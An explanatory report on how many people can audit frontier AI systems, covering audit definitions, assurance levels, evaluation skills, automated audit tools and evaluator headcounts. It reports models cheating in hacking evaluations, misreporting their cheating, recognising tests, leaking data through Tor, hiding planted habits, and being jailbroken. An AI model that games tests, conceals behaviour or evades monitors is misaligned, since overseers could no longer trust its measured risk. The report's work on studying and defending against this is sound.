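# How many people can actually audit a frontier AI system

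## What it means to audit a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write prose and computer code, answer questions in chemistry or law, and carry out tasks on a computer by itself. A few companies build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cost alone keeps the group small, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These developers test their systems for dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. An audit is an outsider's check on that safety work, using information the public does not have.

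Developers build an AI system in stages. They first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the strengths of a neural network's internal connections, its "weights", until the network captures the patterns in that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they shape the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Finally, they build a system around the model. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Many systems also include filters that block harmful requests.

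The developer can use the finished system internally, release it to customers, or both. A release normally comes with a "system card", a document that reports the tests and known risks. Developers keep changing models, filters and tools afterwards, so an audit finding may no longer hold two months later.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code to exploit a security flaw or whether it deceives its users. Red-teaming is less structured and more hostile. Testers try to make the system fail by rewording a forbidden request or wearing down its refusals over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. Red-teaming can prove that a system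 has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

Who does the checking also matters. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who examine algorithms for bias and other harms, sorts audits by the auditor's tie to the company. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit, contractors a second-party audit, and people with no contract with the company a third-party audit. When the hiring-software firm pymetrics marketed an academic review of its code as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and its employees had co-written it.

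*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an audit for frontier systems. The paper defines it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must draw on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper counts a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best, and it mostly leaves aside models whose weights anyone can download.

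Their definition of "third party" is looser than the 2022 one. A paid evaluator under contract can qualify if the fee does not depend on the findings and the lead auditor holds no direct stake in the company. Under the stricter 2022 definition, hardly anyone could audit a frontier system, because a developer is unlikely to show its secrets to people who have not signed a contract.

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for audits but does not conduct them, according to a report at its launch (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). So the paper is advocacy, and some of its co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models and would presumably get some of the auditing work. Its definitions are still the most usable available because they specify what each kind of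 check would miss.

An audit of a frontier AI system covers the company as much as the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to clear one part and assume the whole is safe. A flagship product can be safe while a riskier internal model runs with fewer controls. Someone can relax a filter the week after the test. Thieves can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without the public product's safeguards. A company may also cheat deliberately. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran clean only during emissions tests. With AI, the model can also behave differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

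### The four AI Assurance Levels

No auditor can rule out everything, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far a sceptic could rely on them, using AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4).

At AAL-1, limited assurance, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. It queries several versions of the model through an API (an interface for other programs), reads the model's intermediate reasoning, and can switch the safety filters on and off. It also gets an organisation chart, some interviews and signed statements from the company, which it takes largely at face value. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. The team will miss abilities that only skilled prompting reveals, systems the company has not mentioned, and any intentional concealment. The paper's very uncertain estimate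 of the price is $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. At this level, auditors no longer rely mainly on what the company tells them. They repeat a sample of its internal tests and read its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. They also inspect samples of training logs, interview staff across departments, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

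AAL-3, high assurance, removes the need for most of that trust. Several accredited auditors stay for years. They have full access to the models' internals, can examine any decision, and receive records of computing power complete enough to expose a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer must pay them. A very sophisticated deception could still defeat them, for example through compromised monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to prevent that too, with tamper-evident logs, hardware that produces signed records of its own configuration, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that share no dependencies. It is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

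In January 2026 auditors had reached only AAL-1, in a few early pilots. The paper judged AAL-2 feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. It considered AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Any count of auditors therefore has to be for a specific level, because a team that can deliver AAL-1 may be far from able to deliver AAL-3.

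### How present assessments compare

The paper also sets the outside assessments of early 2026 beside the full auditing that its authors want:

| | Outside assessment, January 2026 | Full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; detail depends on each agreement | Standard public reports, with a justification for redactions |
| Access | Mostly what any user has; a few deeper pilots | Comparable to a trusted internal engineer's, in secure environments |
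| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | Equal to other safety-critical fields, or better |
| Standardisation | Emerging norms, one-off contracts | Clear professional norms, with incentives behind them |
| Monitoring | Snapshots with an unknown shelf life | Continuous; assurance drops automatically when a system drifts |
| Scope | Mainly what the model can do | The whole organisation, including security and governance |
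| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | Every frontier developer |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill | Access and income secure whatever the findings |
| Ecosystem | A small number of specialist evaluators and government agencies | A mature mix of public and private auditors |

Nothing in the right-hand column exists in AI yet, and the left-hand column rests partly on the authors' own experience because so little is on the public record. The problems in different rows also make one another worse. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days, which limits rigour however skilled they are. An evaluator who hopes to get access to the next model also has a reason to go easy on the current one.

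### Four borderline cases

A university group that runs a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions, on a model through its public interface is doing an evaluation. This falls short of an audit, even if the group is fully independent and the work is excellent, because the group sees only what any customer sees. In an older tradition, outside work of this kind does count as an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives as a leading example of a third-party audit the work of ProPublica journalists, who showed that a commercial risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The journalists could show this using only the scores and what the defendants later did. But much of what matters about frontier systems never reaches the public interface, such as the version without filters, the model that only staff use, or the test that the company ran and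 did not report.

A developer's own red team probably has better access and more computing power than any outsider, but it answers to the company whose product it is judging. Brundage and colleagues exclude internal audit departments too, even those with some separation from the product teams. The Frontier Model Forum lets internal assessors do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the colleagues who ran the original tests. Aviation's record supports the stricter view. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management.

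A government institute that tests a model before release and reports its findings only to the developer might meet the letter of the definition, since it is a third party and sees non-public information. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both found problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed, so this work can be useful even when it is unpublished. But testing what a model can do is only part of checking a company's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues also want outsiders to get at least a summary of an audit's scope, level and conclusions, and without one the test reassures only the government and the developer. The secrecy doesn't change the count of people who can audit, because staff who can do this work in private could also do it if the results were published.

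The last case is an expert who reads documents and never touches the model. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models, working from the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work "holistic review" and warns that documents record the intended design, which may differ from what actually runs, and that a reader cannot match a hands-on attacker at finding new vulnerabilities. Reading can still count as an audit when a thousand test runs do not, because the definition depends on the company's claims and its private evidence for them, and handling the model is only one way to examine those.

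### The argument from four conditions

The benchmark group lacks access, and the red team lacks independence. An auditor needs both, along with the skill to find what the company missed and the resources to look for it, including time, money and computing power. If an audit requires all four and each is scarce, then fewer people have all four than any headcount suggests, though both premises and the inference could be wrong.

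Auditors might be able to do without one of the four requirements. They would not need deeper access if tests through the public interface reliably exposed the dangers that matter. Independence would also be unnecessary if whistleblower protections made an internal team's findings as trustworthy as an outsider's.

Kahn writes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge, and that AI companies often hire them away. Brundage answers in the same article that no one person needs both. A "dream team" could draw on an audit firm, a firm of hired hackers, a safety nonprofit and a university. This is a good answer, and it means we should count complete teams rather than people. But teams would still be scarce if any necessary specialist were in short supply and software couldn't fill the gap.

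Access is scarce as long as developers choose who gets it. It would stop being scarce if developers, or a law, opened the same material to every qualified applicant. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier companies, and fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them help if they disclose their holdings. Requiring independence does not really limit the number of auditors if such safeguards are good enough, or if plenty of qualified people have no such ties.

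The premise about resources looks like the weakest, at least where money is concerned. An AAL-1 audit at $600,000 is well under 1% of what a leading system costs to develop, and according to the paper, even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. Time is harder to provide, because a levy does not add weeks before a launch.

Finally, the conclusion depends on how the conditions overlap. Suppose there are 400 skilled people, an invented figure, and that half have access, half are independent and half have the resources. If these conditions are distributed at random, 400 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 50 people meet all three. If the same people meet all three, because an evaluation organisation supplies them to its whole staff, the answer is 200. If access goes mainly to people who are not independent, the answer could be close to zero. Jobs at developers make this last case more likely, because they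 provide access and computing power but remove independence. Good evaluation nonprofits make the second case more likely. If most of the few hundred people whom Brundage and colleagues place at specialised evaluators get all three from their employer, the headcount is roughly right and the argument fails.

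## The skills an audit takes, and how far software can supply them

Most outside assessments test for a dangerous ability. Hacking is a good example because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a lot about its hacking tests. The testers have to choose the risk, build tasks, draw out the model's best performance, check for cheating, read the records, estimate the uncertainty and write a conclusion. Few people would be good at all seven.

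### From a risk to a set of tasks

The testers first decide what harm worries them and who might cause it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) calls this risk modelling, which means tracing the path from an ability, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. If the attacker is a beginner, the prompts should be as clumsy as a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from records of real conversations. If the attacker is a well-funded group, the testers have to push the model much harder. Risk modelling often needs sensitive information about threat actors, which gives a government institute an advantage that machine-learning talent can't replace.

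Then someone has to build the tasks. In a "capture the flag" task, the testers hide a string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A program can score the result by checking whether the model has the string. Larger simulations, called cyber ranges, require the model to complete a series of such steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) used a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

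Specialists usually have to write these tasks from scratch, because a model's training data may include solutions to public challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the security firm keeps its own tasks private for this reason. Hard tasks can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

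The test environment also has to keep the model from acting outside it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. The agents had acted against real people and organisations. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities.

In a biology evaluation, biologists might write open-ended questions and a marking guide that a second model applies, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. These comparisons are slow, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every danger.

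### Getting the model's best performance

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Testers reword prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, find ways around its refusals, and write a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They tune these methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, since tuning on the measured tasks would inflate the score. In 2024 AISI said it was still far from being able to claim that its elicitation matched what a motivated attacker could achieve.

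The computing budget is the best-measured part of elicitation. Testers limit the number of tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an agent can use per attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the field's typical budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

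The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, so a team that stopped at 2 million would report that the model was nearly harmless. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

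AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. No model completed one cyber range, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

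More computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. The March study had too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely.

A single run isn't expensive either. AISI's runs averaged around $10 at the 50-million limit, and the most expensive cost under $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. But money only helps a team that knows its limit is too low. AISI dates the change to November 2025, so a competent newcomer who followed the methods of a year earlier would have got the wrong answer.

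### Cheating, and models that recognise tests

A successful run can also mislead, because the model may have found the flag by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI checked had tried this. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the target or probed the scoring software. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure.

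Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is little use. Models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Auditors therefore have to rely on the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish.

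The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. CAISI also warns that reading a sample is risky because cheating can be infrequent. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing none of it. The reader also has to know the task well enough to tell an ingenious solution from a forbidden one, and may have to connect events hundreds of pages apart.

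Auditing is harder when a model can tell it is being tested. If it behaves better during tests, or deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, testers will underestimate the risk, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. In June 2026, while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) saw the model reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. It is difficult to hide the clues that a model can use to work this out. In an April experiment by AISI, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute and a human operator despite countermeasures.

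Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic measured how realistic automated audits look, using a score on which 50% would mean that an audit passes for real use as often as real use does. Audits for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) scored 4.6%. When the researchers gave the auditing software real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the score rose to 32.8%, but the audited models did not cheat significantly more or less. Perhaps recognising an audit did not affect whether the models cheated, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognise. Companies tend to keep these materials private, so the realism of an audit depends partly on the auditor's access to them.

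### From results to a conclusion

The statistics are fairly standard at first. AISI uses a bootstrap, redrawing its tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and recalculating the time horizon each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on luck. This method works badly once a model solves nearly every task. AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes a person 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 almost always finished the longest tasks, so the upper limits of their estimated time horizons were very uncertain. The testers then have to return to the second step, because someone has to write harder tasks.

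GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem for METR, which measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Counting the model's cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The choice of rule changed the estimate about 24-fold, while the top of the first interval is only 8 times the bottom. METR considered none of the figures robust.

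After its own measurement failed, METR still had to assess the model's danger. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This may well have been right, but the evaluators had no textbook method for reaching it and had to judge how far to rely on the developer's numbers.

### Where people learn these skills

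The table sorts the skills by where people can probably learn them, judging from what each step involves.

| Step | Main skills | Where people learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Tracing how attackers cause harm | Security, biosecurity and intelligence work |
| Building tasks | Finding software flaws, or laboratory biology; containing capable agents | Security and biology; containment partly inside a few organisations |
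| Elicitation | Prompting, further training, scaffolds; knowing when a model has more to give | The techniques are common in machine learning; the judgement comes from developers and specialist evaluators |
| Checking for cheating | Recognising shortcuts and faults in a test | Mostly specialist evaluators and developers |
| Reading transcripts | Subject knowledge; familiarity with how agents behave | Subject knowledge is common; the familiarity is not |
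| Estimating uncertainty | Statistics | Common in machine learning and the sciences |
| Writing a conclusion | Judging what weak evidence supports | A few organisations, and partly other safety-critical industries |

People practise the rarer skills best on unreleased models, with the filters off and the raw reasoning visible. Even a good security engineer without such access has not had the chance to develop them. Skill and access therefore tend to belong to the same people, which keeps newcomers out.

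Outsiders can practise some of these skills on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. With these tools and a modest computing budget, an outsider can practise elicitation, watch agents cheat and read long transcripts. They would be a few months behind the frontier and would lack practice with a developer's internal evidence, but it seems training could close that gap.

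### No accepted credential

A newcomer who learned all these skills would have no accepted way to prove it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) state in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. They describe the pool of qualified people as small, and say that developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire overlap heavily. Without a licence to check, anyone hiring an evaluator has to rely on reputation and previous contracts.

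Their main proposal comes from forensic science, where laboratories test analysts on samples with known answers. An evaluator would have to show that they can design a test, apply a method, interpret the result and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Where possible, the examiners would add test cases to the evaluator's ordinary work without telling them, to find out whether they are as careful there as in an exam. An accredited body would run the tests under an existing international standard for proficiency testing, ISO/IEC 17043.

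Kalkar and colleagues would add a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' certificate in AI governance. Evaluators would have to renew it periodically and could specialise by sector or region. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to assess AI systems, would need staff with current credentials to keep its status.

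The blind tests look like the strongest part of this, because they measure what people do. But they require an examiner who knows the right answer, as when someone plants a flaw in a model to see who finds it. They can't test whether people correctly judge whether a new frontier system is safe, because nobody knows the answer. The paper also separates skill in a method from the method's validity. An evaluator could flawlessly run a hacking test capped at 2 million tokens and still badly underestimate what the model can do.

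A useful credential would also have to be renewed more often than every two years, the term of one of the association's privacy certificates. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, even on small budgets. Two years at that pace is about five doublings, so the tasks would be some thirty times longer by the time an evaluator had to requalify. For now, the people best able to write the exam are the same small group that the credential is meant to enlarge.

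### Audits run by software

If people with these skills are scarce, software might do some of their work. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 for anyone to use. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and carries on a long conversation with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested.

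Measuring how well such software works requires knowing what it should find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 bad habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of an open model. They used two methods to plant each habit and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 sessions and made ten guesses after each session. A session counted as a success if any guess was right.

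With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of sessions. The best extra tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. They helped the agent notice a model that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 sessions, up from 17) but made it less successful with a habit concerning animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on high-stakes sabotage and don't cover every bad habit. The agents also sometimes didn't use a helpful tool or guessed wrong despite good evidence.

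Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of sessions on models that had learned their habit from written descriptions. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, most of the benefit disappeared. A frontier model that had learned to hide something might well be more like this second group.

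These figures probably understate what software can do now, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are much more capable. But the scoring is generous, because a successful session can still leave a person with nine wrong leads, and a real audit has no answer key to identify them. The results may also depend on how people set up the software. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the background material given to an automated auditor can affect what it draws out of a model.

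### Software that helps people read

Other tools leave the judgement to a person but make the transcript manageable. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program from AISI and Meridian Labs that lays out an agent's work on a timeline. Models label each stretch of activity, and a reviewer can click from a label to the original text. In the example, an agent spent almost 13 million tokens writing a machine-learning paper and launched sub-agents 79 times, which few people would read through from beginning to end.

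Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. This measures consistency, but the labels' accuracy is unknown, because the same model can make the same mistake five times and Pilditch and colleagues had no independent human labels to compare with. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", either because the agent had few ideas or because the software missed them. When the researchers traced how sub-agents used one another's files, they could not classify the purpose of 558 of 922 accesses.

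AISI's monitor for cheating has been checked more thoroughly. The team repeatedly revised it to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases that people had found by hand, but AISI still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. Software errors can be harder to notice in a large investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the analysis agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers and that their errors went unnoticed for some time, although the work would have been infeasible without the agents.

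### More auditors, or busier ones?

A tool that lets an expert review ten systems instead of one is valuable, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can audit. That number rises only if the tool lets someone do an adequate audit who couldn't do one before.

The closest evidence comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), in which 71 auditors worked both with and without AI agents. With the agents, the average share of red-teaming attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the auditors frequently accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, so the agents may have discouraged them from judging for themselves what they had found.

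Current reading tools also need experts at the start. In Transect, someone has to define the categories for each family of tests, and its guidance is to consult specialists when the task materials leave gaps. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, described a similar system in which experts first set the success criteria and the review rules. An expert could do this once and less experienced colleagues could reuse the result many times, so teams might grow while relying on the same few experts. For now, the evidence weakly suggests that these tools make experts busier, but better models could change that quickly.

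An experiment could settle how far software can supply these skills. It would recruit experienced evaluators, along with security engineers and machine-learning researchers who have never run a frontier evaluation. A random half of each group would get the tools, and everyone would have the same time and computing budget. Participants would examine models with planted habits, such as those from AuditBench, mixed with clean models to catch false alarms. They would also read transcripts that contain known cheating. The experiment could borrow from the design of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), in which reviewers look for errors in an AI-written paper for up to an hour, some with only the paper and its code and others with an audit agent as well.

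The organisers should include cases where they know the tool is wrong, to see who notices. They should also run the tool by itself, because if newcomers using it do no better than the tool alone, the newcomers are adding nothing.

The pass mark should be the average score of experts without tools. Suppose experts score 60 out of 100 without tools and newcomers score 20. If the tools raise the experts to 80 and the newcomers to 40, the newcomers are still below the pass mark, so there are no new auditors. If the newcomers reach 60 and also catch the tools' mistakes, more people can audit, at least for the kinds of problems the organisers planted.

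The sample size matters because experts are scarce. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups is n = 16σ²/Δ² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 25 points and Δ is 20, n is 25. Testing whether the tools help newcomers 20 points more than they help experts would take about 50 people in each of four groups (newcomers and experts, with and without the tools). That means about 100 experts, a large share of the few hundred people at specialised evaluators. Comparing newcomers who have the tools with experts who don't would be more useful and would take only 25 experts.

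## How many people do this work, and where they are employed

Nobody keeps a register of the people who test frontier AI systems, so it is hard to say what share of them 100 experts would be. Estimates have to rely on team pages, job adverts, budgets and the names on published evaluations, which don't all measure the same thing. An institute's total staff includes people who write policy and run the payroll, and even its technical staff includes researchers who may never test another organisation's model. Hardly anyone publishes the number of people who do test frontier models, which is smaller still.

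### Who ran 519 evaluations

The evaluations are better documented than the people who run them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. It counted 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of them, about 353, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, slightly more than two per card.

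There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones worked with several developers. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, surveyed AI companies in 2025, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British government institutes as testers of its o3 model. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors who would work inside the company, again including METR and Apollo. So if five developers each bring in two outside evaluators, they may be using only three organisations in total.

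The evaluators' money also comes mainly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and in some cases from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. Some evaluators in a small field will inevitably share funders, but the researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. METR's supporters, for example, include the UK AI Security Institute, which itself tests the same developers' models.

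With so few funders, one decision can shrink several teams. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue may overstate the problem, since a charity can record a multi-year grant in a single year, and $6.5 million would cover about two more years of spending at the 2024 rate. Still, it is hard to offer someone a career when funding is this uncertain.

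The mapping can only include what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and one company told the Future of Life Institute that it preferred not to identify its own. These omissions would make the outsiders' share look too small, but developers also run tests they never publish, which would make it look too large. It therefore isn't clear whether the 68% is too high or too low. The mapping also counts evaluations regardless of the labour involved, so an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark counts the same as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards. For that reason, the 68% doesn't measure the share of people who work for developers.

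### Outside evaluators

On 22 November 2026, METR's team page listed 27 technical staff and 6 operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff. At least 27 people therefore do technical work at METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two days earlier, reports METR's latest measurements of what public models can do. Three of its 11 contributors are not among the 27, including METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes.

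That evaluation therefore took about a third of METR's technical people, although probably not all of them full-time. Anthropic had also given six METR employees access to its internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If none of those six worked on the evaluation, 17 people were committed to the two projects. An organisation of this size can run perhaps three or four such projects at once.

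Much less information is available about the other evaluators. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, which would have paid for roughly 10 to 19 people if each cost between $150,000 and $290,000 a year including overheads. Some of them will have been developing safety methods instead of testing other people's models.

Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, Irregular specialises in hacking, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and the nonprofit Transluce builds tools for examining models. There is no published figure for how many of their staff test frontier models, and counting everyone they employ would overstate the number. On its first anniversary, for example, Apollo Research (2024) described three teams, of which one ran evaluations, one studied the inner workings of neural networks, and one worked on governance.

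Adding up staff lists can also count the same person twice. Twelve organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical account of the group, found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. This overlap has little effect on the number of testers, because board members rarely run tests, but it means that the twelve organisations are not entirely separate groups of people.

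### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star, puts the total staff at roughly 100. The two figures don't quite agree, because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Perhaps the newspaper rounded down or counted only the researchers. A total of 100 to 150 seems a fair guess.

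Only some of the technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models, since it also researches ways to make models safer and how AI systems influence people. Its September 2026 job advert, *Control Red Team*, describes the red team as "about a dozen people" who have spent two years breaking developers' safeguards. Other teams run the hacking, biology and autonomy tests, and AISI doesn't publish their sizes. The teams probably have several dozen testers in total.

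By the end of 2025, AISI's experts had tested more than 30 leading models in about two years, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That is about one every three and a half weeks, which leaves little time to retest a model after the developer has changed it. In April 2026, they took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a method that defeats the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI responded with a fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

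Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and about six times its total funds. Published comparisons of the two therefore vary widely depending on whether they include the loan.

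Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI employs 100 to 150 people, CAISI employs at most about 33 to 50, though it can borrow staff from other agencies. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that in May 2026 the government assigned pre-release model testing to TRAINS, an interagency group that CAISI oversees.

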